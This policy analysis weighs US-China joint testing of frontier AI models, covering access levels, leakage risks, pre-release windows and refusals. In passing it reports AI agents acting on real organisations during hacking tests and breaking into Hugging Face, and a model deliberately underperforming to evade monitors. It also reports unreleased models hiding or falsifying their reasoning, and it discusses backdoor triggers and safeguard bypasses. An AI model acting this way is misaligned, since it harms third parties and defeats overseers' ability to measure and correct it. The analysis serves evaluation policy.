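If each side offered one model that was already on sale, the exchange would therefore favour Beijing. Washington could ask for something else in return, such as a Chinese developer's unpublished safety results. Or it could limit the test to an American open-weight model, but then neither side would learn much.

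American companies gain from Chinese openness too. According to Tao, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train a system code-named Avocado. A comparison of what the two countries learn from each other should include such uses as well as China's distillation of American models.

### Are Chinese companies closing their best models?

Washington's advantage lasts only as long as Chinese companies publish their best work, and some already keep important models closed. ByteDance does not publish the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, with engineers wanting to publish everything and managers more interested in API revenue.

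So far these companies do not seem to have withheld a much better model from American testers. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's API-only Qwen 3.6 Plus, released at the end of March, scored 149, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 152. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally good.

Beijing has also considered limiting open releases. In July, Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that analysts thought new rules might be imminent. Cheung and Wang write that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models. The legal scholar Chen Bing has proposed that developers register basic models, that the strongest models go through a security review and export controls, and that technology vital to national security normally stay closed. Moonshot still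 published Kimi K3's weights later in July, a day early. In August, Webster pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that observers had predicted a clampdown since January 2025, but releases had continued.

Chinese companies have good reasons to keep publishing their weights. A Zhipu executive quoted by Cheung and Wang said that Americans "just don't accept your API", so a Chinese company has to publish its weights to reach them. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to popular models. But these reasons would weaken if companies found they could earn more by charging for access, and the House committee believes this phase has already begun.

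The clearest change came on 3 December 2026 with a new DeepSeek policy. A model approved for DeepSeek's own online service now needs a separate approval before the company publishes its weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says DeepSeek rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area faces only the standard checks. One that equals the best closed models in any area can be released for download only if DeepSeek finds a sufficient margin of safety. DeepSeek will also test the model without its filters before publishing the weights.

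The policy does not stop DeepSeek from publishing its strongest models, and DeepSeek decides whether the margin is sufficient. But DeepSeek is most likely to withhold models that equal American ones at hacking or biology, and those are the models American officials most need to examine. If DeepSeek offered such a model only online, CAISI could test it only through an API, with DeepSeek's filters on, and DeepSeek would have a record of every question. A joint test without the filters would then be far more useful to Washington than a test of GLM-5.2 is today. The results of DeepSeek's own tests, which the company has not promised to publish in full, would also be far more useful.

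## What would a joint test reveal that other sources do not?

What a joint test reveals depends mostly on what the host lets the visitors do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of access. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change all its inner workings.

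These groups suit outside testers whom a company broadly trusts. Even the lowest group includes versions of the model without safeguards and the full text of the model's reasoning, which is a lot of access for rival states to give each other.

### From public queries to the weights

Either country would learn almost nothing new from supervised queries to the released versions of the other's models, since Chinese users reach American models through proxy services and Americans can download most Chinese ones. Such queries would also make a poor test because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, filters can hide what a model can do and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics.

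Testers learn much more when the developer removes the safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or provide a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, UK AISI has tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that no customer can buy. A malicious tester could also use such a model to prepare a real cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

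A test of the safeguards themselves reveals ways around them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such a test, which began in May 2025. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to repair its software and retrain some of its filters. Attackers without this access would have found some of the weaknesses much harder to discover.

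An allied institute has good reason to report every weakness it finds, but a rival's team could withhold one for later use. The host would have a record of the attempt that exposed it, but someone would have to notice that attempt among thousands of others.

A model's full reasoning can show testers whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused. A rival could also train its own models on that reasoning, so the host might let visitors read it only on site, without making copies.

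Grey-box access can include the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, and is right 70% of the time. A tester who sees the scores can calculate that 70% from a single query, while one who sees only the answers and asks 100 times will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points.

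But a visitor could also work out part of the model's design from the scores. The model computes them from a list of internal numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,000, every set of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 patterns. A visitor who collected slightly more than 8,000 sets would find that each new one was a combination of earlier ones, and could tell the width from the point where this began. American developers seldom publish that number. An engineer could do little with the width alone, though it would improve outside estimates of a closed model's size and training cost.

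Some testers also train the model a little further on their own data to bring out abilities that don't appear in normal use. The visitors learn from this how easily someone could undo the safeguards, but their data has to pass through the host's computers. In a test of weapons knowledge, that data might be among their most sensitive information.

White-box access gives testers the best chance of finding a hidden behaviour, such as one triggered by a secret phrase, because queries have proved an unreliable way to find them. It also carries the greatest risk of theft, since testers can use internal signals to reconstruct parts of the model. A host can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting visitors run only certain analyses.

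| Access to a closed American model | What it adds to a test | Does China have it already? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the version on sale | Ordinary behaviour | Yes, through proxies |
| Queries without safeguards | What the model can do on forbidden subjects | Only in part, from jailbreaks and published scores |
| Full reasoning | Why the model failed or refused | Mostly not |
| Token scores and further training | Precise estimates and hidden abilities | Only where companies sell such access |
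| Internals or weights | A search for hidden behaviours | Not unless someone has stolen the weights |

For a downloadable Chinese model, the United States already has everything in the table.

Testers may also ask for documents, particularly about the training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which could write code that drew a unicorn. That seemed impressive, but would be less so if the training data contained many such drawings. A tester who saw the data could check, but would also learn part of how the model was made. Such knowledge is valuable because, according to an estimate in the same paper, better designs and methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months.

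Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access to models and documents, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but neither the United States nor China is likely to offer the other anything close to it.

### What allies have tried

In late 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), each institute ran its own tests during a limited period before the model's release, on a version without the full safeguards, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

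The American hacking test used 40 puzzles from a public collection called Cybench. o1 had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 100 messages per attempt, so the test took at most 40,000 messages, far fewer than the big distillation campaigns. o1 solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 35% for the best older model. The British institute set 47 tasks, 32 of which were private. On the tasks suitable for technically skilled non-experts, o1 solved 79% and the best older model 90%. Each institute ran its own tests, so Britain could benefit from the American results without handing over its private tasks.

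The wider network of AI institutes has kept to less sensitive material. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, held in 2025, in which Singapore, Britain, Japan and other members tested anonymised models on public tasks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using software tools.

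In the hacking part, three institutes ran two models on the same public puzzles with the same settings, then varied the settings. Raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A rival could have learned much of this without taking part, by running the puzzles on its own.

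The network has also published its general advice on elicitation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese testers can already read that advice, so Americans would lose nothing by repeating it to them. Sharing techniques that work on one particular model or task, however, could tell them something new.

Allies still argue about early access to new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first, so the dispute was about who tested first rather than about leaks. By October the administration had reversed the request, according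 to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has no legal power to demand models and depends on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Chinese testers would need the goodwill of the same companies and the consent of a White House that is much warier of China than of Britain.

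### What testers reveal about themselves

The visitors have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe the resulting conflict with sets. Let P₁ be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and R₁ the information the owner needs from the testers. P₂ and R₂ are the same things for the testers. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

P₁ ∩ R₂ ≠ ∅ and P₂ ∩ R₁ ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The testers might need a version of the model without safeguards. The owner needs to know that the testers are keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to read their queries.

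The queries contain the visitors' test questions, which can show what the visitors know and fear. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that testing a model's knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks can require detailed questions with correct answers. If American testers kept returning to one step in the production of a nerve agent, their Chinese hosts could infer that American specialists consider that step the main obstacle.

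The host could also spoil the test by training on the questions. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set for this reason and kept the fully private one off OpenAI's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne also cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it would know when the testers were coming.

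Testers also show their hosts how to improve a model's performance. In the o1 test, the institutes noticed that the model often made mistakes when using software tools, so they changed their instructions and added ways for it to recover from errors. A developer who watched this could build similar improvements into its product. Bucknall and colleagues, in their paper on cooperation between rivals, cite an older example, telling a model to "think step by step". Testers use this instruction to improve performance, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. If Americans tested a Chinese model on Chinese servers, the Chinese developer would learn such techniques.

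A hacking test can also reveal information about the testers' own computers. In the o1 test, the institutes' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on a practice machine, and the software then sent back the result along with all earlier results. If the model runs on the host's servers, the host can therefore keep a copy of everything the practice machine displays.

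An AI agent can learn quite a lot about the organisation testing it. UK AISI (2026) reported in April that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Agents can also act outside the test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If an agent in a joint test attacked a Chinese company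 from an American government network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. To prove otherwise, the Americans might have to show Chinese investigators how the network worked.

Chinese and American testers would also learn about each other. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's about once a week in the summer of 2025. In meetings like these, each side would find out who the other's specialists were and what they were good at, and perhaps who was unhappy at work or short of money. An intelligence service would want this information when looking for recruits. Experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed records of the American o1 tests. Washington would probably keep such people away from Chinese visitors, but the joint test would then lose some of their expertise.

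Personal contact also has benefits. RAND points out that earlier contact between specialists helped the United States share permissive action links with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

Much of what a joint test reveals is about the testers rather than the model's owner. American officials would therefore have to protect the testers they sent to China as well as the models they showed to Chinese visitors. Chinese testers would have to expose more of their methods, because they cannot test the best American models at home.

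### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk?

The paper by Bucknall and colleagues covers technical cooperation on AI safety in general, not only testing. It distinguishes four risks: cooperation might speed up progress in dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets in other fields, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

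The paper rates each risk in four areas of cooperation. Verification is research into ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is shared software or computing power, and evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
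|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols rate best because they mostly consist of common knowledge. Evaluations rate worse, partly because they may reveal elicitation techniques. Infrastructure has the highest rating for deliberate harm because a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with shared software. Although verification and protocols are rated as the easier areas, Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against evaluations or infrastructure.

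No risk in the table is rated above "moderate", but each rating covers a wide range of activities. These range from testing whether a model gives biased answers, which requires no secrets, to testing whether it could attack a particular country's power grid, which might require many.

The ratings are also reasoned judgments. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure what leaked in any real exercise, and they left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. They seldom consider what the rival already knows, though they do note that shared research software might add little to the large amount already available.

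Researchers could measure part of the leakage by giving one group of engineers the full records of a test and another group only the scores, then comparing how much each group improved a model. This would give officials at least one number to debate, though it would not cover recruitment or state secrets.

### Reducing the leaks, and the cost of doing so

The simplest precaution is to choose a harmless subject. An earlier exercise by the network examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart gave agents 12 everyday tasks in areas such as customer service, and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle private data. Chinese and American testers could run similar tests without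 revealing any knowledge of weapons. They would find real faults, but neither government would learn whether the other's models could hack into its power stations.

For more dangerous abilities, each state could test its own models under a common protocol without admitting the other's testers. But the network has found that small changes in method can greatly affect results, and testers often have to read transcripts to discover that a faulty test computer has lowered a score. If the two governments kept their transcripts secret, Washington could not tell whether a Chinese model had failed because it was weak or because the test was broken.

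States could also report only whether a model passed or failed. That result contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a set of transcripts may contain many millions of bits.

But a pass or fail can be misleading. In an example from ISED, a model succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, with an uncertainty range of 74% to 89%. If the agreed threshold were 80%, nobody could be sure whether the model's true success rate met it. Participants in the third network exercise also concluded that testers need to look at how an agent carries out a task, since it can behave dangerously on the way to a harmless result.

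ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes a similar scheme for biology. A rival government doesn't fit easily into either scheme, because it may need the results as much as an ally does but is trusted less. For dangerous test questions, ISED recommends describing how the testers wrote and checked them, perhaps with a few invented examples. A Chinese reader could then judge the quality of an American test without seeing the questions, but could not repeat the test.

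Testing on the owner's machines protects the weights but can let the owner see the testers' queries. Some companies offer not to store queries, but the testers may have no way to check. The owner could also present a weaker model than the one it intends to release. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing about its design and, in the longer term, using cryptography to prove that the tested and released models are the same.

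A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needed to know. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on someone they both trusted with some of their most valuable secrets. Another possibility is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the computer's owner. However, an early demonstration of this approach could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the testers.

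Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the risks with precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything visitors do, escorts and confidentiality agreements. Most of these would also work with Chinese visitors, but an American company would find it very hard to sue a Chinese ministry for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

A short visit also limits what testers can collect. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses.

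Restrictions like these can make a test less accurate, and its value may fall much faster than its accuracy. In the earlier example, a state whose existing sources were right 80% of the time gained 3.8 units from a perfect test. If the test is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of errors in the existing sources, the gain is 1.9. The gain falls to 0.8 at 80% accuracy and to zero at 70%, because at 70% no result would improve the state's decision. The host might still be giving away secrets in a test that inaccurate.

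Hosts should therefore restrict what visitors take home before they restrict what visitors can try. Chinese testers could work with a model with its filters off, read the transcripts in a supervised room and take out only the agreed scores. They would still remember some of what they had read, but the test would be far more accurate than one with the filters on.

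## Does pre-release access give warning of a rival's next models?

Testing a model before its release gives the visiting government time to prepare, as well as information about what the model can do. How much time depends on when the developer gives the government's testers access.

### From training to release

A developer saves versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. Its own staff often start using an early version before the final one is ready. Outside testers get access later, sometimes only briefly, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had for about a week. Some models are then released to a few chosen customers, and most eventually go on general sale.

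Anthropic says it opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, and began a limited release on 7 April. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model's hacking skill, its knowledge of weapons and other dangers. If they started on the same day as Anthropic's staff, they had 42 days before the limited release. Ordinary customers could first use a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

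OpenAI gave the public more notice of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had announced days earlier that it was delaying Astra because of the hacking abilities the model showed in safety tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for hacking, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

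For Chinese models, most of the useful public dates fall on or after the day the model goes on sale. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and American and British testers released their first results on day seven.

| Model | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February | Limited release, 7 April | 42 |
| Mythos-class models | Limited release, 7 April | Fable 5 on general sale, 9 June | 63 |
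| GPT-6 Astra | Delay announced, shortly before 10 August | General release, 3 September | More than 24 |
| Kimi K3 | On sale, 16 July | Weights published, 27 July | 11 |

### The thirty-day window

The US government now has a standard arrangement for early access to American models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

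It covers only what the order calls "covered frontier models." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability, and a developer can ask about a model still in development. The agencies must protect the developer's secrets, including from their own insiders. If Washington thinks its own officials need such rules, it would presumably want much stricter ones for Chinese visitors.

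An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Wang (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article on the Chinese military's news site, adds that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The article appeared 13 days after Trump signed the order and described the NSA's role. So China does not need a joint test to learn that American agencies may get a model about a month before anyone outside the company and its testers.

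The White House finalised the working rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell which models the rules cover or whether they stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the rules do prevent such sharing, a joint test with China would need an exception.

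### How many days would a tester gain?

Suppose the order had already applied to Mythos Preview, and a foreign government's testers had received the same 30 days as American agencies.

| Who | First access | Days ahead of an ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 105 |
| Testers with a 30-day window | 8 March | 93 |
| Approved partners | 7 April | 63 |
| Ordinary customers, through Fable 5 | 9 June | 0 |

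The testers would have used a Mythos-class model 93 days before an ordinary customer could. But their government would have gained much less warning, because Anthropic publicly described the model's capabilities on 7 April. If the tests took a week, the government would have had the results on 15 March, 23 days before that announcement. A state that needed three months to repair its networks could have done about a quarter of the work in that time.

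The gain would have been even smaller for Astra. A 30-day window before the 3 September release would have opened on 4 August, about when OpenAI announced the delay. The testers could have measured Astra's hacking skill a few weeks before OpenAI published its rating, but their government would have known about the danger anyway.

American testers would have gained more from the same access to Kimi K3. Their access would have begun on 16 June, and at the speed they worked in July, they would have had results on 23 June. That is 23 days before the model went on sale and a month before they actually published results.

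All these figures measure warning of a release, which is useful against criminals and other outsiders who can't use the model until then. It is much less useful against the rival state itself, whose agencies may already have the model. The NSA, which spies on foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones, helps to run the 30-day scheme. A Chinese team that tested an American model during those 30 days would get access no earlier than the NSA, which is probably the agency Beijing fears most.

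### The case for early access

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that the United States should keep talking to China about AI for its own protection. She said at an Asia Society event in July that talks let Americans see the direction Chinese developers are taking and their "successes and failures" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

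Failures are the most interesting item on her list. Americans can download most of China's successful models, but Chinese developers seldom describe their failed experiments. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a training method had wasted six months, American officials would learn something about the next model that they could not get from the current model's weights.

Chu was speaking about talks in general, and a joint test would not necessarily prompt such remarks. Chinese engineers would have to take part, rather than diplomats like those Beijing sent to Geneva in 2024, and Beijing restricts the engineers' travel.

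She also asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument for contact may persuade a sceptical audience in Washington, but it would also confirm what Chinese security officials suspect about American visitors, which makes the contact harder to get.

Early access has a more practical use if the testers can repair the software the model would attack. While OpenAI was testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, the model found and used two more that nobody had known about. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, describes a previously unknown flaw that Astra found in a widely used database system. An attacker who could reach the database over a network could have used the flaw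 to run their own code there. Irregular is also reporting its findings.

China would gain more than the United States from using a rival's unreleased model to find software flaws. The best American models are better at hacking than the best Chinese ones, so an unreleased American model might find many flaws that Chinese defenders had missed, while an unreleased Chinese model would find few that American defenders could not find with their own. But Chinese testers could keep those flaws secret and use them to attack American systems that run the same software.

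Washington has worried about who gets access first, even with a close ally. In September it asked for new models to be kept from British testers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The administration has since dropped the request, but it is hard to imagine China getting access before Britain.

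Measured results can also correct rumours that overstate or understate a model's abilities. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 model made China's lag look much shorter than CAISI's tests did, and a White House that planned its defences around DeepSeek's figures would have hurried unnecessarily. Chinese officials have to judge the strongest American models largely from announcements by companies that want to sell them and from anonymous remarks by worried employees. A test might show them that a model was less dangerous than they feared, or that they should already have started repairs.

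### What the testers would miss

A state can test only the models a developer submits, and developers already choose which ones to submit. Anthropic used to give British testers systems at several stages of development, but in September it did not let them test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). If a company can withhold a model from an ally's institute it has worked with for years, a rival's institute cannot count on seeing every important model.

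Testing one model also reveals little about the models that follow it. OpenAI resumed a large training run for later versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released Astra itself. A team that had spent August testing Astra would have had no access to these later versions. Its government could still have learned of them from OpenAI's post of 1 September, which mentioned the training run.

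Two or three tests over a year would be more informative than one. If each new Chinese model solved 15 percentage points more of a hacking test than the one before, American officials could make a reasonable guess about the next. A warning would matter most if a developer changed its methods or suddenly got many more chips, but in those cases the guess would be wrong.

A model may also score below its true ability, most simply because of the version that testers receive. Fable 5 passes certain customer questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a visiting team that tested the customer version would partly be measuring Opus 4.8.

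A host could also instruct the model to do badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI designed those monitors and can read the model's full reasoning, whereas a foreign team would have only days or weeks and might see only the answers. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but a government that wanted to hide a model's strength would push it just as the testers did.

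Honest hosts can make mistakes too. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Mythos also scored too high on many of the company's tests for them to show how strong it was, so Anthropic relied more on trends and on reports from staff who used it every day. Visitors would not have those reports unless the host shared them.

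### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The largest gap in any scheme tied to release dates is that it misses models their developers never release. During a hacking test earlier in 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Fortune (2026), a model that OpenAI has neither released nor named played a key role, and the company has since deactivated it. Because that model was never released, a test scheduled for the month before its release would never have taken place.

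Such models may become more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written misleading versions of it. Staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

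The sources are anonymous, and some want their employers to slow down, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But there is public evidence that the gap is real. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. The proof does not show how good the model is at breaking into a power station, and Mills gives no scores that would.

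Much less is publicly known about the models that Chinese laboratories keep to themselves, and the best clues are indirect. Anthropic saw MiniMax collecting Claude's answers for a model MiniMax had not yet released, and Chinese companies' closed models have so far scored about the same as their downloadable ones. Liang Wenfeng's estimate that China has 5% of America's computing power also makes a hidden Chinese lead less likely, because a company short of chips has less to spare for a powerful model that earns nothing. None of this rules out a secret model built for one purpose, such as hacking, which might need far less computing power than a general-purpose model.

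Even if both governments wanted joint testing, it would be hardest to arrange for these models. If OpenAI and Anthropic struggle to contain a model in their own laboratories, they will not want to give access to foreign visitors who bring their own software and unfamiliar tasks.

### Other ways to see a model coming

Governments already have ways to follow a rival's progress without joint tests. Most give less detail than a test would, but some give warning much earlier.

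| Source | What it can show in advance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Names of coming models, delays, danger ratings | Whatever the company prefers to hide |
| Leaks from staff | That a much stronger model exists | Usually scores and dates |
| Hiring | Skills and subjects a developer is adding | Whether the work succeeds |
| Chip purchases | How much computing a developer could use | What it uses the chips for |
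| Satellite images of data centres | New buildings and their power and cooling equipment | What the computers inside are doing |
| Regulatory filings | Registered products, spending, major business risks | Results of internal tests |
| A pre-release test | Measured ability of one model | Models that nobody submits |

Data centres take many months to build, so satellite images can show that a developer is preparing for a much larger training run long before it has a model to test. The images cannot show whether the run will work, and a test result comes after the run, when the developer already knows whether it worked.

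China learns more about the United States from these sources than the United States learns about China, because American companies and their employees talk so much. OpenAI announced Astra's delay, its danger rating and the training of its successors before customers could use it. Anthropic has said that it delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In September the head of its alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, and American law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks to their business.

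But a company's silence is not reliable evidence that it has no new model. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, the strongest model in the company's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, which is much weaker. A Chinese analyst who relied on that report would have missed the most important American model of the spring for six weeks.

American officials have fewer public statements to work with, and records of China's chip purchases omit smuggled chips. China's internet regulator publishes the names of registered AI services, but officials can't judge a service's hacking ability from its name. Washington has a source that Beijing lacks, because American companies can see which of their models Chinese developers are distilling and what those developers ask about.

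A joint test could make these other sources easier to interpret. Suppose American analysts know roughly how many chips a Chinese developer used for one model, and a test shows how well that model attacks computer networks. If satellite images then show a data centre three times the size, the analysts can better estimate what the next model will do. This would be useful to Washington even if the tested model were harmless. Beijing could make the same estimate about American developers, who rarely publish how much computing they use.

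### What would a refusal mean?

A government might also hope to learn something when the other side refuses to submit a model. How much it learns depends on how often developers refuse for innocent reasons.

Suppose American officials think a new Chinese model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that its developer would refuse to submit a dangerous model for testing 60% of the time. If the developer would also refuse to submit a harmless model 40% of the time, to protect its trade secrets, a refusal should raise the officials' estimate only to 39%. If testing were so routine that the developer would refuse to submit a harmless model only 5% of the time, a refusal should raise their estimate to 84%.

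If testing were routine, a developer's agreement to a test would also be evidence about the model. The chance that a submitted model is dangerous would fall to 15% before anyone had tested it. The state in the earlier worked example prepares only when the chance is above 20%, so it could stop preparing as soon as the developer agreed to the test. A developer that understood this might submit a dangerous model and disguise its strength.

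The dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it is to interpret a single refusal to share a model. Anthropic had let British testers use Mythos 5, although that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. During those tests, Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions that UK AISI recorded on the live internet, and Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests. In Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions occurred in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. A British official who thought Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because it behaved worse than Mythos 5 would therefore probably have been wrong.

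Between rivals, innocent reasons for withholding a model would be even more common. Chinese developers must consider trade secrets, travel restrictions and their own security ministry, and American developers might need White House permission. Because the American threshold for a covered model is classified, Beijing could not tell whether Washington had withheld a model or judged it too weak to matter. A refusal would be more informative if the two governments first agreed publicly which models each should submit, such as every model above a certain score on a known test. They would still have to trust each other to report the scores.

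### What each country would gain

Washington would get no warning from a joint test of a Chinese model that is already on sale. A test of an upcoming model could give it up to about a month's warning. The most valuable part of that month might be the time before the developer publishes the weights, after which it can no longer recall the model. Under its new policy, DeepSeek approves a model's online service and its weights separately, so the obvious time for a test is while the model is available only online. If American testers found a serious danger then, DeepSeek could strengthen its safeguards or keep the weights private. Both countries would benefit, since criminals can use a downloaded model against Chinese networks too.

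Washington would learn the most from testing secret Chinese models, but it is least likely to be invited to test them. It will have to rely on spies, satellite images, chip records and the mistakes of Chinese developers who use American models.

China's position is different because it cannot download the best American models. Testing a model already on general sale would come too late to warn China of its release, but could still show what the model does without safeguards. Testing an upcoming model could give China several weeks to repair its networks if Washington granted access early enough. If Chinese testers had to wait until American agencies and trusted partners had finished, they might get no advance warning. Anthropic, for instance, released two forms of version 5.1 at the same time, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users.

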